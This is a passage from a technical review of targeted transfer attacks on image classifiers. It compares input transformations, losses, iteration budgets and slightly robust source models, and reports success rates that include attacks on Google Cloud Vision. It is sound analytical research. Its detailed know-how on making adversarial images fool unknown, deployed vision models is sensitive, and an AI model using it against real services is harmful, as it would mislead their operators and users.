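The two papers' results for DI agree closely, so their other results can reasonably be compared. RDI beats SU on all three black-box models, most clearly on Inception-v3, and takes only one gradient evaluation per iteration. ODI does better than both.

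Timings depend heavily on the code. Wei and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per image for SU and 2.6 for ODI. Byun and colleagues measured 6.0 seconds per image for ODI and 2.7 for DI on ResNet-50. In Peng and colleagues' tests, ODI took 14 times as long as DI.

ODI's gains don't seem to depend much on curved surfaces. With DenseNet-121 as the source, drawing the image only on a book gave 52.8% on Inception-v3, compared with 53.5% for package, pillow and book together and 17.1% for a ball. A book's surface is nearly flat, so it mainly changes the image's size, angle and perspective. Gu and colleagues accordingly class ODI as a variant of DI and a form of data augmentation.

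### Simple scaling

Peng and colleagues use the term "self-universal" more broadly than Wei and colleagues. A photograph often contains several objects, and a classifier's output tends to depend mainly on one of them at any given size. Resizing the photograph can change which one. Their self-universal hypothesis is that a perturbation transfers better if it also makes the classifier treat the overlooked objects and textures as evidence for the target class. They recommend much stronger transformations than DI uses.

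They tested the simplest one, which only changes the size of the perturbed image. The following results are for attacks from ResNet-50 with margin calibration and 900 iterations, averaged over seven convolutional networks and seven transformers:

| Transformation | Average targeted success | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.28 |
| DI | 22.4% | 0.29 |
| RDI | 27.3% | 0.29 |
| ODI | 58.1% | 4.08 |
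| Scaling only | 54.7% | 0.31 |
| S4ST | 79.8% | 0.41 |

Scaling alone nearly matches ODI in less than a tenth of the time. The full method, S4ST, adds other random transformations and scales separate blocks of the image independently. Scaling alone accounts for 54 of the 79 percentage points that S4ST gains over no transformation.

Peng and colleagues call scaling both sufficient and necessary for targeted transfer, which goes beyond their evidence. They listed the 50 classes that the source model ranked highest for each clean image at various sizes, then measured how far each attack pushed those classes down. Attacks that pushed those classes down further also transferred better, including five whose transformations don't change the image's size. But a strong targeted attack will usually push other classes down anyway, so the correlation fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that scaling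 is necessary.

Scaling looks less exceptional in the group's later analysis in *S4ST*. Liu, Peng and colleagues ran full attacks with each basic transformation, and scaling reached 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing and 48.4% for perspective changes. DI did poorly partly because its range of sizes was narrow. Tuning raised its average from 22.4% to 36.6%, and combining enlargement with shrinking over a wider range gave 56.8%.

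Colour changes also help, although they don't bring out objects of a different size, so overlooked objects can't explain the whole benefit of strong transformations. Average success was 74.3% with block-wise scaling. Adding random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue raised it to 80.8%, and adding flips raised it to 83.0%.

Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the effect of scaling to the standard training of vision models, which repeatedly crops random regions of images and enlarges them. Different networks therefore learn to recognise similar features at many sizes. A perturbation that still works after scaling on the source model is more likely to use these shared features. Wei and colleagues' attack enlarges regions with RandomResizedCrop, the same function that standard training uses.

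In a direct comparison with ResNet-50 as the source, ten target classes and 15 black-box models, SU averaged 26.8%, ODI 54.2% and S4ST 77.7%. SU used only DI as its transformation, so the comparison doesn't show what SU would add to a stronger transformation.

### Placing the target class in every region

*Everywhere Attack* starts from a different explanation of failed transfers. Maps of which pixels influence a prediction show that two networks often rely on different parts of the same image to detect the target class. In one example, an attack with VGG-16 as the source concentrated the evidence for "marmoset", a small monkey, in the lower part of a flower crown. ResNet-50's detection of a marmoset depended on an area towards the lower right of the image, and the attack failed.

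The proposed remedy is to spread evidence for the target class throughout the image. At each iteration, the attack divides the perturbed image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random. For each chosen block, it makes a copy of the image that keeps only that block and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then adjusts the perturbation to make the source model assign the target class to all nine copies and to the whole image.

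Each block keeps its original size and position and contains only its own part of the perturbation, whereas SU enlarges a clean region and adds the entire perturbation to it. A perturbation with one large marmoset could pass SU's test, but the blocks require many small marmosets.

With VGG-16 as the source and cross-entropy, the method raised the overlap between the networks' areas of attention. The source model's area covered 38% of ResNet-50's before the change and 65% after it. The targeted success rates, averaged over four black-box models after 200 iterations, also rose:

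| Attack | Source model | Without blocks | With blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-50 | 21.1% | 36.8% |
| Logit loss | ResNet-50 | 38.6% | 49.7% |
| SU | ResNet-50 | 42.2% | 50.7% |
| Cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 | 8.7% | 30.5% |
| Logit loss | DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 38.5% |
| SU | DenseNet-121 | 28.8% | 39.8% |

The blocks require ten gradient evaluations per iteration instead of one, but the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gains. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the blocks raised the success rate with the logit loss from 9.1% to 22.3%. In Qin and colleagues' tests, averaging ten random resizings per step barely raised the success rate.

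*Everywhere Attack* also repeated the grey-image experiment, using 100 target classes. With the logit loss, the blocks raised success from 64.9% to 70.5% on VGG-16, but only from 3.6% to 5.0% on Inception-v3. The blocks thus improved universality across images much less than they improved transfer to another network. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 showed several small copies of the target instead of one large one.

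### A separate cause or another form of augmentation?

The best evidence for a separate cause is that SU still helps after strong augmentation. When Wei and colleagues added it to ODI with ResNet-50 as the source, success rose from 89.9% to 92.8% on DenseNet-121, from 81.0% to 91.7% on VGG-16 and from 66.9% to 72.0% on Inception-v3. But SU also doubles the number of transformed images per step, and the second image alone may explain part of the gain, because extra images help ODI even without SU. When Liu, Peng and colleagues averaged ODI's gradient over ten random drawings per step, average success rose from 73.7% to 87.0% on convolutional networks and from 42.5% to 63.6% on transformers.

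SU's benefit also overlaps with the block method's. With ResNet-50 as the source, SU beats the logit loss by 3.6 percentage points without blocks, but by only 1.0 point with them. With DenseNet-121, its lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.3. The two methods probably correct much the same weakness, since success rates of 40% to 50% leave plenty of room for further gains.

Most of SU's benefit with the logit loss therefore seems to come from a form of augmentation. The similarity term is harder to classify. It contributed most of the gain with cross-entropy, and ordinary augmentation has no equivalent of it, but its effect may depend on cross-entropy's fading gradient.

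A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations. One attack would enlarge a clean region and then add the full perturbation, as SU does, while the other would add the perturbation before enlarging the region, as ordinary augmentation does. Both would use the logit loss, the same random regions and two gradient evaluations per step. If the first attack transferred better, that would show that keeping the perturbation fixed while the background changes has a benefit of its own.

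## Was the targeted gap an artifact of too few iterations?

The argument that older tests exaggerated the targeted gap has three premises:

- Most tests of targeted transfer stopped before success on the black-box model had levelled off.
- Running the attack longer raises targeted success greatly.
- Untargeted success had already levelled off, so longer runs would have added little to it.

If all three hold for the same attack, short runs overstated the gap. Zhao and colleagues argue this, though they find the short runs "somewhat understandable" because research on untargeted transfer had used them too.

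Most tests stopped early, but Liu and colleagues' 2016 attacks barely transferred even after the loss on the source model had converged. Suya and colleagues found that researchers usually test untargeted attacks at ten iterations but have no standard number for targeted ones.

More iterations greatly increase targeted success only if the attack also uses random resizing. Several early attacks used momentum alone, so hundreds of extra iterations would probably have made little difference.

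Untargeted success levels off early in attacks that use all three additions, but in Qin and colleagues' tests, the plain untargeted attack kept improving well after ten iterations. Their plain targeted attack never passed 5.5% success. The two tests used different pairs of networks, but they suggest that running the plain attack longer could widen the gap between untargeted and targeted success.

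The argument therefore works well for attacks with random resizing and poorly for the oldest experiments, which also lacked a suitable attack.

### How the claim changed between versions

In the first version of their paper, from December 2020, Zhao and colleagues claimed that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because of a blind spot in their tests. Gu and colleagues repeat this as a finding in their 2023 survey. By May 2021, Zhao and colleagues had removed this wording from their draft's abstract, but they still blamed the practice of "unreasonably restricting attack optimization". In the final abstract, they write more neutrally that attacking with few iterations "has largely limited the attack convergence".

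The claim about the logit loss became stronger over the same period. The May 2021 abstract calls the loss's results competitive with those of attacks that train a model for each target class, while the final abstract calls them better. The conclusion sections of both versions say that targeted transfer "is not as difficult as current work concludes".

None of this rules out a gap. Both texts also say that making Google's image-labelling service return a chosen label is much harder than removing the correct one. A gap also makes logical sense, because any image that the black-box model assigns to the target class also counts as an untargeted success, so the targeted rate can't exceed the untargeted rate on the same set of images. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* says that an untargeted attack can be regarded as a targeted attack on the easiest class.

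Zhao and colleagues also suggest why a gap should remain after convergence. They infer from the visible traces of the target class in their unbounded perturbations that targeted transfer depends on robust features, which many models learn and people can recognise. An untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing non-robust features, patterns that help a classifier but that tiny pixel changes can destroy. If this is right, the two attacks rely on different kinds of features from the source model, and more iterations can't remove that difference.

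### Splitting the gain between the loss and the iterations

Two changes separate the weak attacks of 2020 from the strong ones: a longer run and a different loss. Zhao and colleagues' results from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 allow a comparison of each change alone with both together:

| Loss | 20 iterations | 300 iterations | Gain from the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 42.6% | 15.7 points |
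| Logit loss | 29.3% | 72.5% | 43.2 points |
| Gain from the logit loss | 2.4 points | 29.9 points | 45.6 points for both changes |

The separate gains of 2.4 and 15.7 points add up to 18.1. The other 27.5 points, 60% of the total, appear only when the attack uses both the logit loss and more iterations. With cross-entropy, much of a long run brings little improvement, and a short run ends before the logit loss does much better than cross-entropy.

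This means that no single share of the gain can be attributed to the iterations. Lengthening the run adds 15.7 points if done before changing the loss and 43.2 if done after. Averaging the two orders attributes about 29 points to the iterations and 16 to the loss.

The same calculation gives different results in other settings. The last row below covers Zhao and colleagues' test with five source models that closely resemble the black-box model, where the longer run had 100 iterations:

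| Source and black-box models | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Logit loss only | Longer run only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 24.0% (+6.7) | 30.4% (+13.1) | 62.7% (+45.4) |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 3.0% (+0.6) | 4.1% (+1.7) | 9.4% (+7.0) |
| Five related models to a sixth | 51.6% | 57.8% (+6.2) | 87.7% (+36.1) | 88.1% (+36.5) |

On VGG-16, 25.6 points of the 45.4-point gain require both changes, which is similar to the result on DenseNet-121. With five related source models, the longer run alone provides almost all of the gain. Stopping too early was therefore the main problem in that setting, the one where Li and colleagues had tested the Poincaré-triplet loss at 20 iterations.

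All of these attacks, including those with 20 iterations, used random resizing, so the tables show what a longer run and a better loss add to an attack that already has it. They can't show how either change would have affected the attacks of 2016 or 2017.

### How much of the gap closed

The gap also depends on untargeted success, so a gain in targeted success doesn't necessarily shrink it. Zhao and colleagues plot untargeted success over the run but don't list it for each pair of networks. Untargeted success can't exceed 100%, though, so it's still possible to set a lower limit on how much the gap shrank.

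On DenseNet-121, the 20-iteration attack with cross-entropy reached 26.9% targeted success. Untargeted success cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between the two was at most 73.1 points. If untargeted success stayed constant, running the attack longer with cross-entropy closed at least 21% of that gap. Running it longer and changing the loss added 45.6 points, which closed at least 62%. On VGG-16, the shares were at least 16% and 55%.

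The result was very different for Inception-v3. When Qin and colleagues attacked it from ResNet-50 with all three additions, the gap was 80.6 points at ten iterations and 74.8 points at 400. The longer run closed only 7% of the gap, even though targeted success rose sevenfold and the targeted attack used the logit loss.

The same change removed most of the gap on one black-box model and almost none on another, so an average over the two would not describe either accurately.

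Inception-v3 is also a poor source model. After 300 iterations with the logit loss, its attacks reached at most 5.3% on any of the other three networks. That maximum was on DenseNet-121, where attacks from ResNet-50 reached 72.5% with the same loss and number of iterations. Changing the source model from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 therefore adds 67 points, more than changing the loss and the number of iterations together.

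Zhao and colleagues suggest, as earlier research had, that the skip connections in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 may help perturbations transfer. They also suggest that Inception-v3 may be hard to attack because of its mix of filter sizes and its two auxiliary classifiers. They did not test either explanation, and they left the low success rates on Inception-v3 for future work.

### Harder target classes

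An attacker who can choose an easy target class faces a much smaller gap. Zhao and colleagues ranked all 1,000 classes by the score each received for the clean image, then attacked with targets from second place down to last. Weng and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the black-box model, and added their own losses. The targeted success rates were:

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1000th |
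|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, original test | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Cross-entropy, repeat | 77.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 7.0% |
| Logit loss, original test | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |
| Logit loss, repeat | 83.7% | 83.2% | 74.5% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 52.4% |
| Temperature of 5, repeat | 91.3% | 88.7% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 58.8% |
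| Margin calibration, repeat | 87.4% | 81.7% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 43.1% | 23.0% |
| Angle loss, repeat | 92.4% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% | 66.3% |

In the original test, cross-entropy did best on the second-ranked class, so a researcher who tested only that class would have chosen the wrong loss for almost every other target. Performance fell by 64.8 points with cross-entropy between the second-ranked class and the last, but by only 31.0 points with the logit loss. The choice of loss therefore matters most for the targets that are hardest to reach.

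With the best loss, the success rate was still 26 points lower for the hardest target than for the easiest. These attacks ran for 300 iterations on a favourable pair of networks, so stopping too early is unlikely to explain the gap. Some target classes are further from the image than others.

*Everywhere Attack*, which spreads evidence for the target over many blocks of the image, supports the same conclusion. With ResNet-50 as the source and the logit loss alone, it reports average success rates of 38.6% on random targets and 25.8% on the least likely ones after 200 iterations. Spreading the evidence over blocks raised these averages to 49.7% and 36.1%, but the difference between them stayed about the same.

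#### Why the two tests disagree on cross-entropy

The repeat matched the logit results to within two points at every rank, but its cross-entropy success rates were 12 to 23 points lower. Chance can't explain this difference, because the standard error of a success rate over 1,000 images is at most about 1.6 points. Different images, networks or budgets are also unlikely explanations, since they would have changed the logit results too.

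Comparing the 500th-ranked class with randomly assigned targets helps to locate the problem. Random targets rank about 500th on average, so an attack should do about equally well on both:

| Loss | Random targets | 500th-ranked class |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, original test | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy, repeat | 42.7% | 23.7% |
| Logit loss, repeat | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Temperature of 5, repeat | 77.8% | 75.8% |
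| Margin calibration, repeat | 76.5% | 51.6% |
| Angle loss, repeat | 77.2% | 79.2% |

The two papers' results agree for cross-entropy with random targets. The unexpected drop occurs only in Weng and colleagues' rank test, where it also affects margin calibration. Margin calibration's weak results on low-ranked classes may therefore come from the same unknown cause rather than a weakness of the method.

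Several simple explanations apply to cross-entropy but not to margin calibration. Rounding errors could weaken cross-entropy, but they hardly matter for margin calibration, which keeps the target probability below about 0.73. A change in the overall scale of the logits could also weaken cross-entropy, but margin calibration divides out any common factor.

A difference in the momentum code would fit both results. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks during a run, while that of margin calibration becomes very large whenever the two highest logits are nearly tied, because the loss divides by the gap between them. Such a near-tie is likely when the target class overtakes the top class. Without normalised momentum, a few early iterations could therefore outweigh the rest of the run with either loss. If the random-target test included the normalisation and the later rank test left it out, these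 two losses would do worse in the rank test and the others would be largely unaffected.

This is only a guess, and neither paper describes such a difference. Rerunning cross-entropy on the 500th-ranked class with both versions of the momentum code would test it. Until then, the original cross-entropy figures are safer to use because they agree with the random-target results in both papers.

### Google Cloud Vision

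Tests on a commercial service show how large the gap can be when the black-box model is truly unknown. Zhao and colleagues attacked 100 images that Google Cloud Vision had labelled correctly. They built the perturbations on all four of their networks together, for 300 iterations, and then checked the labels that the service returned:

| Loss | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
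| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% | 44 points |
| Poincaré-triplet | 8% | 44% | 36 points |
| Logit loss | 18% | 51% | 33 points |

Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss more than doubled targeted success and left untargeted success unchanged, which closed a quarter of the gap between them. There was no comparison with short runs, so the effect of the number of iterations is unknown.

The scoring makes the gap look smaller than it would if only the top label counted, as in the other tests. The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. An attack counted as a targeted success if the target class appeared anywhere in this list, and as an untargeted success only if the correct class disappeared from it. Under the top-label rule, targeted success could only be lower and untargeted success could only be higher.

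The untargeted figure of 51% also comes from images optimised for a target class. An attack designed only to remove the correct label might do better, which would widen the gap. But Google's labels don't exactly match the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhao and colleagues counted labels with similar meanings as the same class, but some targets may have had no good equivalent, which would lower targeted success for reasons unrelated to transfer.

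With 100 images, a measured rate of 18% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 27%. The gap is too large for sampling error to explain, and it appeared again in Weng and colleagues' test, where it was 35 percentage points with the logit loss, 38 with a temperature of 5 and 30 with margin calibration.

Weng and colleagues also compared targeted and untargeted success on defended versions of ResNet-50. One was trained on images with altered textures, one on mixtures of augmented images (AugMix) and one on adversarial examples. In a fourth defence, a separate network cleaned each image before an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it.

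| Defence | Cross-entropy, targeted | Cross-entropy, untargeted | Logit loss, targeted | Logit loss, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered textures | 65.9% | 90.9% | 85.6% | 97.6% |
| AugMix | 15.5% | 66.8% | 37.9% | 81.2% |
| Cleaning network | 7.8% | 57.0% | 11.8% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training | 3.5% | 53.2% | 11.0% | 63.9% |

The logit loss raised both targeted and untargeted success rates against every defence. The gap between them fell from 25 to 12 points for the model trained on altered textures, but grew by about three points for the cleaning network and the adversarially trained model, where untargeted success rose more. A better loss can therefore strengthen a targeted attack without closing the gap.

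Longer runs may not help when the source model is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. Weng and colleagues found that perturbations made on the transformer ViT-B/16 overfitted to it after more than 20 iterations, so they stopped at 20. The logit attack's success rate on a second transformer, DeiT-B, fell from 1.6% at 10 iterations to 1.1% at 20, although at 20 iterations the attack succeeded on every image on ViT-B/16.

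### Does the source model matter more?

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) examined whether the source model was the cause of poor targeted transfer. They used Zhao and colleagues' method, with all three additions and 300 iterations, but replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained on adversarial examples. The training perturbations were small, with an $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 0.1 in one version and 1 in another. Springer and colleagues call such networks "slightly robust".

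They chose 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class, and gave each a random target. With a bound of 16, the targeted success rates included:

| Source model's training | Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 40.5% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Logit | 77.9% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Norm up to 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 78.8% | 59.4% | 50.8% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
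| Norm up to 0.1 | Logit | 84.0% | 78.8% | 73.1% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Norm up to 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.9% | 69.3% | 58.2% | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| Norm up to 1 | Logit | 67.0% | 62.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions instead of sorting them into ImageNet classes. It almost never classified adversarial images made with an ordinary source model as the target class, whichever loss the attack used. With the more robust source model and the logit loss, it classified more than a quarter of the images as the target class.

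On DenseNet-121, using either a slightly robust source model or the logit loss raises success from about 40% to nearly 80%, and using both adds only five or six points. On ViT, each alone achieves little, but together they raise success from 0.8% to 33.4%. On most of the convolutional networks, cross-entropy outperforms the logit loss when the source model was trained on perturbations of norm up to 1. The logit loss's large advantage in earlier tests therefore depends partly on the use of ordinary source models.

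#### Why slight robustness might help

Springer and colleagues explain their results by the features that networks use. An ordinary network relies on both robust and non-robust features, and its non-robust features may differ from another network's. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that small perturbations can change. Springer and colleagues found that a slightly robust network's features overlapped substantially with those of every ordinary network they tested, whereas the features of two ordinary networks often overlapped little.

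Attack success against every convolutional black-box model peaked when the source model was trained with perturbations of norm up to 0.1, and fell when the source model was made more robust than that. The best level was different for transformers. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust source model ignores many non-robust features that ordinary classifiers still use, so the attack leaves those features unchanged.

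Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 did not transfer to black-box models that had themselves been trained on larger perturbations, with a norm of up to 3. Success against these models rose substantially as the source model became more robust. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that targeted transfer depends on robust features.

#### A smaller effect in a later test

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* also tried a slightly robust ResNet-50, trained with perturbations of norm up to only 0.01. After 200 iterations, the results were:

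| Loss | Source model | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Ordinary | 44.9% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
| Cross-entropy | Slightly robust | 59.0% | 24.8% | 14.4% |
| Logit | Ordinary | 70.0% | 61.9% | 9.1% |
| Logit | Slightly robust | 78.6% | 55.9% | 26.1% |

The robust source model nearly tripled the logit attack's success on Inception-v3 but reduced it on VGG-16, where Springer and colleagues had found a large improvement. The model was trained with perturbations ten times smaller than theirs, which may explain why the gain on Inception-v3 was smaller but not why success fell on VGG-16.

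The two papers' baselines also differ. With an ordinary ResNet-50 and the logit loss, Springer and colleagues reached 43.6% on Inception-v3, compared with 9.4% in Zhao and colleagues' test, but only 40.0% on VGG-16, compared with 62.7%. So Springer's setup didn't make every attack stronger.

The random transformation is one likely reason. Springer and colleagues describe theirs as a random affine transformation, which can include rotation and shearing as well as resizing. Inception-v3 is sensitive to such choices. In Byun and colleagues' tests, a small change to random resizing tripled success on Inception-v3 but helped only slightly on VGG-16. Springer and colleagues also used different images, rescaled them to fit each black-box model, and may have used differently trained versions of the networks. The 9.4% figure is therefore specific to one attack setup and is not a fixed limit for Inception-v3.

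#### Comparing the two explanations

The source-model explanation only partly conflicts with the iteration argument. Springer and colleagues ran every attack for 300 iterations, so their results show that large improvements were still possible past the usual budget, but not how much of the gain would remain in a short run.

Whether more iterations or a robust source model helps more seems to depend on the black-box model. On DenseNet-121, extending a logit attack from 20 to 300 iterations added 43.2 points in Zhao and colleagues' test, while switching to a robust source model, trained with a norm of up to 0.1, added 6.1 points in Springer and colleagues' test. On Inception-v3, the longer run added 6.4 points and the robust source model added 29.5. On ViT, the robust source model also added 29.5 points to an attack that had already run for 300 iterations. These figures come from two studies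 with different baselines, but the differences are large.

Getting a slightly robust source model is harder than running an attack for more iterations. Springer and colleagues used robust ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained and released, and tested only ResNet-50 because training more networks would have cost too much. An attacker can download the same networks, but would have to train a robust version of most other architectures.

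### Recent results at long budgets

More recent attacks have improved targeted transfer without using more iterations. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* cut the main run from 200 to 160 iterations and added ten iterations of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthens features in one inner layer that support the target class and weakens those that support the original class. It also averages the images it produces along the way.

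With DenseNet-121 as the source, fine-tuning raised success on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3% with cross-entropy and from 37.1% to 53.2% with the logit loss. The shorter cross-entropy run with fine-tuning beat the full 200 iterations of the logit attack without it, so a lack of steps can't have held cross-entropy back. Fine-tuning needs some extra gradient evaluations to find the important features, though the paper calls the added computation negligible.

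Fine-tuning raised the success rate of a logit attack on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 18.7% with ResNet-50 as the source model, and from 26.1% to 34.2% with the slightly robust ResNet-50.

The highest rates in *Everywhere Attack* come from clean feature mixup (CFM). *Everywhere Attack* tested it with and without the blocks, using a bound of 16 and 200 iterations. The following pairs include Inception-v3 and the transformer Swin, the two hardest black-box models in the test:

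| Source model | Black-box model | Logit loss | Logit loss with blocks | CFM | CFM with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 9.1% | 22.3% | 41.4% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Swin | 13.4% | 28.8% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Swin | 10.5% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 43.4% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 2.4% | 6.8% | 12.3% | 29.8% |
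| Inception-v3 | Swin | 0.2% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 11.4% |

From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the attack in the last column succeeds six times as often as the logit loss alone at the same number of iterations. The computation is not equal, because the blocks take ten gradient evaluations per iteration. CFM also needs other images to mix in, unlike the simple attacks. Even so, most of the apparent limit on this pair after 300 iterations came from the attack.

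The source model still makes a large difference. Against Swin, the same combination succeeds on 54.2% of images when the attack is transferred from ResNet-50 and on 11.4% when it is transferred from Inception-v3.

These comparisons include only targeted rates, so they don't show how much of the gap remains. If the untargeted rate from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 were still the 85.7% that Qin and colleagues measured, the gap would now be about 30 points, down from about 75. But CFM and the blocks might also improve an untargeted attack. Measuring the gap reliably would require running an untargeted attack with the same additions until it converges, then testing it on the same black-box models.
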